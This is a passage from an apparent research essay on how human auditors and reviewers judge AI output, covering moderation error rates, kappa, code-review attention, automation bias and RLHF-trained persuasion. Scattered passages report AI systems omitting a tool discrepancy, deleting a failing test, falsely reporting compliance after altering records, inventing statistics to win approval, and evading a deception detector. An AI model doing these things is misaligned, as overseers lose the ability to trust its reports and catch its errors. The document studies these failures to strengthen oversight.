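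A decision can be reversed even if nobody made a mistake. Snap, which runs Snapchat, may overturn a decision that was correct at the time if its policy has since changed. Default rulings can also inflate reversal rates. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, decided about 10,300 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It ruled against the platform in 88% of them, but in most of those cases the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Defaults probably also explain much of the 85.5% that Maynard reports for out-of-court disputes in general.

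Platforms also publish accuracy figures that don't depend on who appeals, but these have problems too. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automatic decisions as accurate. In that period it also reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal, equal to 6% of its removals. This is hard to reconcile with a 2.4% error rate for automatic decisions, although users can also appeal other decisions, such as account suspensions.

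According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company mistakenly removed under 0.1% of all posts on Facebook and Instagram. People produce hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, nearly all of them harmless, so a rate just below 0.1% would still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals a quarter. Comparisons between platforms are no more reliable. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems with consistency and completeness in the new standardised reports of all eight of the largest social networks.

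If an organisation judged its AI auditors in a similar way, by how often developers successfully contest their flags, it would never count the problems the auditors missed. Developers would have good reason to contest flags, but nobody would contest a pass.

### How often careful readers agree

If no later event reveals the right answer, one alternative is to check whether two reviewers agree. Suppose reviewers A and B each read the same 100 explanations and label some deceptive.

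| | B: deceptive | B: not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deceptive | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A: not deceptive | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each applied the label to a random 8% of items would agree on about 85, because both would pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

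Here, chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853, so κ is (0.92 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If A and B had each labelled half of the explanations deceptive and still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that high agreement with low kappa is a known paradox when one label is much more common. For the same reason, the 97% agreement between the autoencoder researchers and their automatic grader is weaker evidence if few of the explanations they graded mentioned a test.

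Real moderators agree with each other about as much as A and B do. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum, whose agreement was 0.46 on a closely related version of kappa. They disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In another study, people sorted about 24,000 tweets and agreed 92% of the time. A majority called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% got that label from everyone, so about three-quarters of the tweets in that 5% had at least one dissenter.

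### The limit this puts on accuracy scores

Gordon and colleagues worked out how such disagreement affects the scores of software that detects toxic comments. Developers usually test this software against the majority opinion of several raters. On 1.8 million comments, each rated by four to ten people, the best published model scored 0.95, meaning it had a 95% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

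Gordon and colleagues instead compared the software's answers with each rater's own opinion. They first had to remove careless answers, whose frequency they estimated from comments that raters had judged twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability p, two of their answers to the same comment will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments that split raters roughly 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p is about 18%. Most of the disagreement on such comments would therefore remain even if everyone paid more attention.

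They then scored an imaginary perfect classifier that always gives the majority's answer, and it reached only 0.73. When it labeled a comment toxic, 77% of raters' settled opinions agreed. But it matched only 49% of the settled opinions that a comment was toxic, because the majority had outvoted the people who held the rest. On a standard image-recognition task, where people rarely dispute what a picture shows, the same correction left a perfect classifier with 91% accuracy.

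Human reviewers face the same limit. If an employer treated A's labels in the table as the answer key, B would have a sensitivity of 50% (4 of 8) and a specificity of 96% (88 of 92). The employer would conclude that B misses half of all deceptive explanations, yet A would get the same scores if B's labels were the key. Reading more carefully wouldn't improve either reviewer's scores unless they also came to agree on what counts as deception. The raters in the toxicity data were members of the public. Auditors who train together might agree more often, though the Reddit moderators didn't agree very closely despite their experience.

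This also makes it hard to tell whether software moderates better than people. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta's newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers in the company's latest tests, but that employees said the systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. Both could be true if the AI is better at clear cases and worse at contested ones. The result for contested cases also depends on whose judgement Meta counts as correct.

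### Time, context and categories

Moderators make mistakes for at least three reasons, and a shorter queue fixes only one of them.

*Too little time* is the most obvious. Valera Zaicev, a Russian-speaking moderator whom Barrett interviewed, first had a target of 60 to 80 items a day, or six to eight minutes each. After he moved to another building, the target rose to 350, or about 80 seconds each. Zaicev says quality fell, and that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up posts that should perhaps come down. But the move also cut him off from Facebook staff who knew the slurs and political tensions of the former Soviet republics, so we can't tell from his account how much of the decline came from the higher target.

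A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to decide a case if context is missing. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, which he took to show a violent death. A quality auditor decided there was too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked the deletion as an error and restored the picture. They argued at length, but the picture did not show whether the baby was dead. More time helps in such cases only if the reviewer can look up the answer elsewhere.

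*Vague or incomplete categories* are harder still. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing an explosion in Vietnam, then restored it after a public outcry and created an exception for newsworthy images. It was clear what the photograph showed, but even a moderator with a whole day to think would have had to guess what the company wanted. Writing a definition may not be enough. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving people a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement. Appeals Centre Europe judges posts by the platforms' own policies, yet it disagreed with the platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up a post reported as hate speech. People bring only disputed cases to the centre, so the rate for ordinary posts would be much lower.

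The split matters when an organisation decides how to spend an audit budget. Doubling the number of auditors would give each item twice as much reading time, but two auditors who mean different things by "deceptive" would still disagree.

### Quotas, distress and turnover

The evidence that quotas make moderators less accurate consists mainly of recollections like Zaicev's. The evidence on distressing material is stronger, but it concerns moderators' health. Gray spent months watching killings and torture, and his doctor then diagnosed a form of post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Digital Trends reported that YouTube limited its moderators to five hours of review a day. None of this shows whether distressed moderators make more mistakes. The closest evidence in Barrett's account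 is that many moderators at a site in Texas reportedly tried to give their work as little attention as possible by playing music or streaming films, but nobody measured how this affected their decisions.

Moderator turnover is equally uncertain. Anecdotal evidence suggested that moderators rarely lasted more than a year or two. A Facebook executive called attrition low, but the company would not give a figure. Most AI transcripts are far less upsetting than a moderator's queue, so auditors' health should suffer less, except among those who read conversations about abuse or violence. High turnover would still be a problem, because new auditors would have to learn how their colleagues apply each label.

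### "Deceptive" and "aware of being tested"

In the rigged-calculator test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct sum without mentioning that its tool had returned a different one. One auditor might call this deceptive because the model noticed the discrepancy and didn't report it, while another might pass it because the answer was right. They could still disagree however long they spent reading the same transcript and internal explanations, because it's unclear whether the label "deceptive" covers omissions.

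"Aware of being tested" is also unclear. It could mean that an explanation mentions tests at all, which an auditor can check in the text; that the model suspected a test, which nobody can observe directly; or that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, which would take an experiment to check, such as rerunning the model without the signs of a test.

Organisations can make labels like these more reliable by breaking them into narrower questions. Two auditors can look up whether an agent's final message contradicts its action log, but they often can't look up whether the agent meant to mislead the user. Narrower questions will not remove every dispute, since Facebook tried the same thing with its detailed rules and its moderators still got more than one case in ten wrong by Zuckerberg's count. The answers would at least show whether auditors disagree about what happened or about what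 to call it.

Unclear labels can also create false trends. Meta's estimate of how often people saw nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. The company attributed the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Similarly, if the share of transcripts labelled "aware of being tested" rose by half between one model and the next, new instructions to the auditors could explain the whole increase. To find out, the organisation would have to mix some old transcripts in with the new ones and see whether its current auditors applied the label to the old ones as often as before.

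## What code review shows about long and interlinked material

A content moderator can judge most posts one at a time, but a programmer reviewing code has to keep several parts of it in mind at once. Code in one file may rely on every order having a delivery address, while code in another file, 300 lines further on, creates orders without one, and each file looks fine by itself. Long explanations can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an agent notes early in its transcript that it must not alter the payment records, alters some two hours later for a reason that sounds sensible, and reports at the end that it followed its instructions. An auditor who read only one of those passages would probably pass it.

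Doubling a transcript from 20 passages to 40 roughly quadruples the number of pairs a reviewer could compare, from 190 to 780. Nobody checks every pair, so reviewers rely on remembering what they have read. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which programmers with a larger working memory were better at finding faults spread over several places. Working memory was only weakly linked to finding other kinds of fault.

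### How many lines an hour

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal code inspections, in which members of a small team studied the code separately and then met to review it together. For system software he gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for the separate study and 150 for the meeting. He advised against meetings longer than two hours because teams got worse at finding errors after that.

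Most companies later replaced the meetings with online tools. The best-known rates for this lighter kind of review come from a 2006 study at Cisco by Smart Bear, a company that sold code-review software. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends 200 lines per review, with 400 as the absolute maximum, at under 500 lines an hour. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, in its review of the company's book, reports that code reviews worked best at about 300 lines an hour or less and that effectiveness "plummets" after about an hour.

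These speeds are far below ordinary reading speed. If a line of code holds about ten words and symbols, 300 lines an hour is 50 words a minute, roughly a fifth of Brysbaert's average for prose. Reviewing a 5,000-token answer at that speed would take 75 minutes instead of 16.

The evidence for the exact limits is weak, because Smart Bear counted the defects that reviewers found per thousand lines and did not know how many the code contained. Suppose two programmers each read 400 lines in an hour. The first finds nothing, while the second finds ten defects and spends three minutes writing up each, so the second review takes an hour and a half and its recorded speed drops to 267 lines an hour. The slower review has the higher defect count, but it was slower because the reviewer had to write up those defects. The hour limit has a similar problem, since a reviewer who has spent an hour on the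 same 200 lines has fewer defects left to find, whether or not they are tired. The advice often comes with a promise that reviewers who follow it will find 70% to 90% of defects, which a count of found defects cannot support.

Slow reading may still help, as the experiment with hurried radiologists suggests. But the "400 lines" and "one hour" figures come from a correlational study by a company with a product to sell, which makes them a weak basis for an organisation's rules for auditors.

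Google keeps its reviews well below these limits. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) drew on logs of 9 million reviewed changes, 12 interviews and a survey with 44 respondents. The median change was 24 lines long, which takes about five minutes to review at 300 lines an hour, and the median developer reviewed four changes a week. Auditors would find this hard to imitate, because cutting a long transcript into 24-line pieces would make each piece easy to read but separate the passages that someone needs to compare.

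Reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to work on later, and fewer that make it fail. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, cite an earlier study in which 75% of the defects found in review were of the first kind. This is partly deliberate, as Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs call readability and maintainability the main goal of review in *Critique*, a chapter on Google's review tool. The number of comments is therefore a poor guide to whether a reviewer would catch a serious fault. An auditor could likewise make many comments about vague wording and untidy steps and miss that the agent had lied.

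### The same fault, first or last

Fregnan and colleagues tested whether an error's position affects how likely reviewers are to find it. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files, under 300 lines in total, without telling them that it contained two planted errors. One error denied a discount to customers at membership level 2, who should have received it. The other doubled the shipping cost for British orders. For about half of the participants, chosen at random, the discount error was in the first file and the shipping error in the last. The rest saw those two files swapped.

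| | In the first file | In the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Found the discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Found the shipping error | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower when it came last. The difference for the shipping error was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance, and Fregnan and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Combining the two errors somewhat strengthens the case for a general effect. Of the 50 people who found exactly one error, 34 found the one in the first file. If position made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

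The participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have read the last file less closely, or been tired or had too much else in mind by then. Afterwards, about three-quarters said the position of the errors had not affected whether they found them.

A reviewer's sensitivity can therefore vary within a single item. Someone who catches 61% of problems at the start of a transcript and 36% at the end will catch about 48% if problems are equally likely in both places, but closer to 36% if agents tend to misbehave late in a long task. A test with all its known problems near the start would make this auditor look much better than they are. The code change in the experiment was within Smart Bear's 400-line maximum, so keeping items to a recommended length doesn't guarantee even attention.

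Records from real projects show the same tendency. On GitHub, programmers propose changes to shared code as *pull requests*, which others can review before anyone merges them. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and for files that contained only tests. Rahman, Codabux and Roy estimate that each extra file in a pull request lowers the odds of any given file receiving a comment by 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%.

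It is less certain whether this lets more faults through in practice. In 330,343 pull requests, Rahman, Codabux and Roy found that 56.7% of files in first position needed a bug fix the next time someone changed them, against 61.5% of files in 30th position. The effect is very weak, and the measure is crude because the bug may have had nothing to do with the earlier review. Reviewers of real code can also start wherever they like, and in one study the paper cites, 44.6% departed from the order on the screen. Auditors have less freedom to change the order, since the later parts of a transcript often make sense only to someone who has read the earlier ones.

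### More code for the same reviewers

AI agents have greatly increased the amount of code awaiting review. The most detailed record comes from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

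| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The shares and totals together imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, even as the queue grew. But the company had also chosen to send many changes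 through automatic approval, so these figures reflect its priorities as well as its reviewers' limits.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to 35%. The 35% and 36% figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, so the close match is partly luck, but it is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention.

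Reviewers who leave fewer comments on AI-written changes are not necessarily reading less. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked the tasks that took up their time, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Reviewers may see less point in writing advice for an agent.

Much of the AI-written code in open-source projects has no record of a human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, and its counts imply that a person reviewed about 16%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged changes that a person and an AI made together. The studies cover different projects and define review differently, and someone may have read a change without recording it.

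Fregnan and colleagues collected pull requests before agents wrote much code, and only 12% of them had a review comment from a person. Pull requests without review comments were normal in open source long before AI, so a high total in the figures above doesn't by itself show how much agents have changed code review.

It is also unclear whether a typical AI-written change is harder to review. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were larger than others (a median of 66 lines against 41) and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after allowing for size. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes in open-source projects were slightly smaller and merged sooner, though the differences were negligible. The evidence that the number of changes has grown is much stronger than the evidence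 that each one is harder to review.

### Whether more faults get through

AI-written code probably needs somewhat more repair than human-written code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later changes that fixed a specific fault in an earlier one. They found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). The code dates from the first half of 2025 or shortly before, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

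In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects until May 2026. Programmers and agents changed AI-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but corrected them at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the AI-written lines and 2.7% of the human-written ones. But a study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers had to undo.

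Such results depend heavily on how researchers measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 versions of one analysis on the same code and reran the designs of five published studies. In each of the five, changing one choice of method was enough to change the result. For Xia and Miller's finding about corrections, that choice was how to decide whether a later change was a bug fix.

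Even a firmly established difference in how many faults surface later would not show that reviewers were missing a larger share, because that number also depends on how many faults the author wrote. If people write 10 faults and reviewers miss half, 5 get through. If an agent writes 12 and hurried reviewers miss 65%, 7.8 get through, which is 56% more. The same increase would appear if the agent wrote 15.6 faults and reviewers still missed half.

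Xia and Miller come closest to separating the two. In projects where the share of changes merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, AI-written code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. This suggests review helps, but the result was only just statistically significant, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

### Tests, and what could replace them for explanations

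Programmers have good reason to read less than they used to, because a computer can do much of the checking. A *test* runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. One test with a level 2 customer would have exposed the discount error that 64% of reviewers missed in the last file, and would have done so wherever the error was. Tests are also best at finding faults that make code fail, which reviewers find less often than maintainability problems. The rate of undone changes at He and colleagues' company stayed flat, which is consistent with the view that people can safely read less.

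But a test covers only the cases someone thought of. If an agent writes both the code and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding. An agent can also delete a test that its code fails, as one did in the session Transluce described. Not all automatic checking is testing, either. The AI reviewers at the company mostly gave opinions about code, and an opinion can be wrong in ways that the result of running the code can't. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review should not replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is good enough.

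Some machine explanations can be tested in nearly the same way. If an agent reports that all 40 of its tests passed, a program can run them again. If it says it left the payment records alone, a program can check the action log, provided the log is complete. An auditor could reasonably spend less time on claims like these.

Claims about a model's internal activity are much harder to test than code. A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score is computed automatically, like the result of a software test, but the version trained on deliberately false summaries scored almost as well as the ordinary one. The score is therefore unreliable in the same way as a software test that wrong code can easily pass.

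Changing the model's activations, as in the carrot couplet experiment, is more convincing. But the steering in that experiment worked only about half the time, and a failure could mean either that the explanation was false or that the steering was too weak. When an explanation mentions a suspicion of being tested, an auditor can also rerun the model without the signs of a test. A change in behaviour would support the explanation, but unchanged behaviour wouldn't refute it, because a model can hold a suspicion without acting on it. Each of these experiments checks one claim and takes far more work than running a line of code, so none of them yet lets an auditor skip most of the reading.

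Bodkin and colleagues instead propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent examiners pick a piece of AI research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If staff could not adequately explain a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 projects at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. No leading AI company has tried this yet. An organisation could question its auditors in the same way about transcripts they had approved, asking how something near the end of a transcript fits with something near the beginning. This would catch auditors who had skimmed, but it would miss those who had read a false explanation carefully and believed it.

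## How a convincing explanation sways its reviewer

A reviewer may pass a false explanation because they did not check it, or because they checked it and it persuaded them. *Automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output with too little checking, strictly applies only to the first case. In both cases the audit record shows a pass where there should be a flag, but the remedies differ. A lighter queue or higher stakes can get reviewers to check more, while a reviewer who already reads closely needs evidence from outside the explanation.

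An explanation from the system under audit can mislead an auditor, and so can a verdict added by an auditing agent. Most experiments have studied verdicts, often with very little text attached.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

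A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans from 20 cases, with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to harmless features. The table compares the two studies by the readers' experience.

| Experience | Mammograms graded correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI marking |
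|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Wrong suggestions hurt mammogram readers at every level of experience, whereas the most experienced aneurysm readers showed no effect. Each aneurysm percentage comes from only 30 readings, however, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm, because the baseline is images with correct suggestions, which may have raised scores. Readers with no suggestion would probably have scored somewhere in between.

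The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study saw a grade without an argument for it, so eloquence can't explain the result. They may have looked carefully and still seen what they expected, though eye-tracking evidence suggests that people often look less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

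Trust and renewed attention can both contribute to a reviewer's change of mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), some trainee radiologists who changed a grade after seeing AI output said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason, so a reviewer can become surer of a decision without having looked again.

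If auditors react the same way, an auditing agent's "nothing suspicious here" will do the most damage on the problems the agent missed. Suppose that statement lowers the example auditor's sensitivity in the same proportion as in the eye-tracking study, from 80% to about 44%. The auditor would then catch four or five of every ten problems the agent missed, instead of eight.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

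Auditors often have to make decisions with no agreed right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much an AI agent influences experts on such decisions. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what caused what) to use Anthropic's Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for farms, and then to recommend either expanding or ending it.

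The analysis involved four choices that reasonable experts could make either way, listed in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). For example, an analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by production. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

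The analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If analysts who ignored the agent still agreed with it half the time, the agent determined about 72% of the choices (72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%). Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

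Both options were defensible, so this measures deference rather than error. Someone with an hour for the whole job may sensibly take a suggestion when either option will do. The analysts may also have had good reason to trust the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, a rule against relying on the agent would have made the work much worse.

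The agent's effect on the conclusion is more worrying for oversight. Its view on the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by only 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Analysts could feel free to make up their own minds at the end, after the agent had largely settled the analysis. An auditor would be in a similar position if they decided for themselves whether a transcript was deceptive but let an AI choose which messages to quote and what to compare them with.

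The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so forgetting alone does not explain these answers.

Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Analysts who repeated its arguments could have done either, because someone who just went along would still need a reason to give afterwards. This is a problem for any audit that relies on reviewers' written reasons, and for comprehension audits too.

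KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the borderline results more than the 86% figure, which is too large to depend on a small change in the analysis.

### Whether written reasons improve decisions

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasons help people judge an AI's advice. If they do, people should follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, and so make better decisions. In the study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

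Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. Rationales increased agreement but did not lead to better decisions than a bare recommendation. Agreement depended on how persuasive the rationale was and whether it was consistent across the judging criteria. Both groups with AI still made better decisions than people working alone, so following its advice helped on average.

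Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. An auditor could similarly miss rare problems if a coherent explanation makes an unusual action sound ordinary. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the related concern that fluent text from generative models could strengthen automation bias, but identifies no study that tested this directly.

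Specific findings are easier to check than a general rationale, but they also strongly influence reviewers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) examined the review of AI-generated video adverts at the company Anoki. An AI checker looked for scenes where the product differed from its catalogue photos, such as trousers with an added pocket. Reviewers accepted 75% of these findings. On 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the checker's output, only 46% of its flags were right.

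The two percentages come from different scenes, and defects were probably more common in the main review, so the comparison is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks. The checker flagged 47% of the 120 labelled scenes and 70% of the scenes in the main review. If more defects caused the whole increase, about 65% of the scenes in the main review had a defect, about 83% of the flags were right, and reviewers accepted too few findings. Agarwaal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust.

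Reviewers marked the product wrong much less often when they could not see the findings. On 60 of the adverts, reviewers who saw the findings marked it wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who did not see them averaged 26%. One person reviewed the same adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without. Extra reading time doesn't account for the gap. The median review with findings took 4.1 minutes, and reviewers who spent at least that long without them marked only 35% of scenes.

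The checker may have pointed out real defects that people miss, or it may have led them to mark harmless scenes. Only true labels for those adverts could show which. Reviewers did reject many findings, including 153 of 187 about mispronounced words. They accepted findings about garbled lettering in 90% of votes, but findings about a product's shape, colour or markings in only 61%. Garbled lettering is obvious once someone points to it, so reviewers may have been checking the findings that were easy to check.

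The findings may also have helped people keep up their effort. Without them, the person who reviewed the adverts both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts and 12% in the last 20. With them, the share stayed between 50% and 61%. The findings may have held the reviewer's attention, or the reviewer may have relied on the checker's opinion instead of paying attention.

### Training a model to win approval

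An explanation can become more persuasive without anyone intending it to mislead. In a common way of training language models, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training favours answers with a high predicted rating. If people approve some wrong answers because they sound right, the training rewards answers for sounding right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. Paid evaluators judged whether the output was correct, without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they caught, on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

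| Output and source of the training reward | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Answers, general preferences of chatbot users | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their output more often. With the first kind of reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the reading questions rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

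The evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Persuasion therefore explains their errors better than neglect does. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

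Evaluators had three minutes to judge passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 16 minutes' reading, so most can't have read them through. They had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find quickly. An auditor on a tight quota would be in a similar position, but one who had read the whole transcript should be harder to fool.

Evaluators of the programs could gather independent evidence by running their own tests, but the training still made errors harder to catch. However, Wen and colleagues had partly built that result into the task. They had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write code that passes simple tests, which were the kind evaluators tended to write.

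When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward had caused the problem, rather than further training itself. This suggests that the risk from a machine explanation depends on how the model was trained. Natural language autoencoders train mainly on reconstruction, so their confabulations should not become more persuasive through rewards for approval. Written answers and reports usually come from models with some training on human approval, so they may carry this risk.

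The study also tested a detector that looks for deception in a model's activations. It was almost perfect on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, with a 99.3% chance of ranking a bad program above a good one. But it did no better than chance on models that had learned to mislead people without researchers intending it, so a tool that passes a test on planted deception may miss deception that arises on its own.

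Wen and colleagues used models with about seven billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later research has looked at what happens when people can talk to the model. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who sent 4,339 prompts to GPT-4 while solving a business problem. When they questioned its suggestions, GPT-4 often defended them with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a wider mix of arguments. The study does not establish how many consultants changed their minds as a result. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation. An auditor who doubts an explanation would likewise learn more from the action log than from asking the same model to justify itself.

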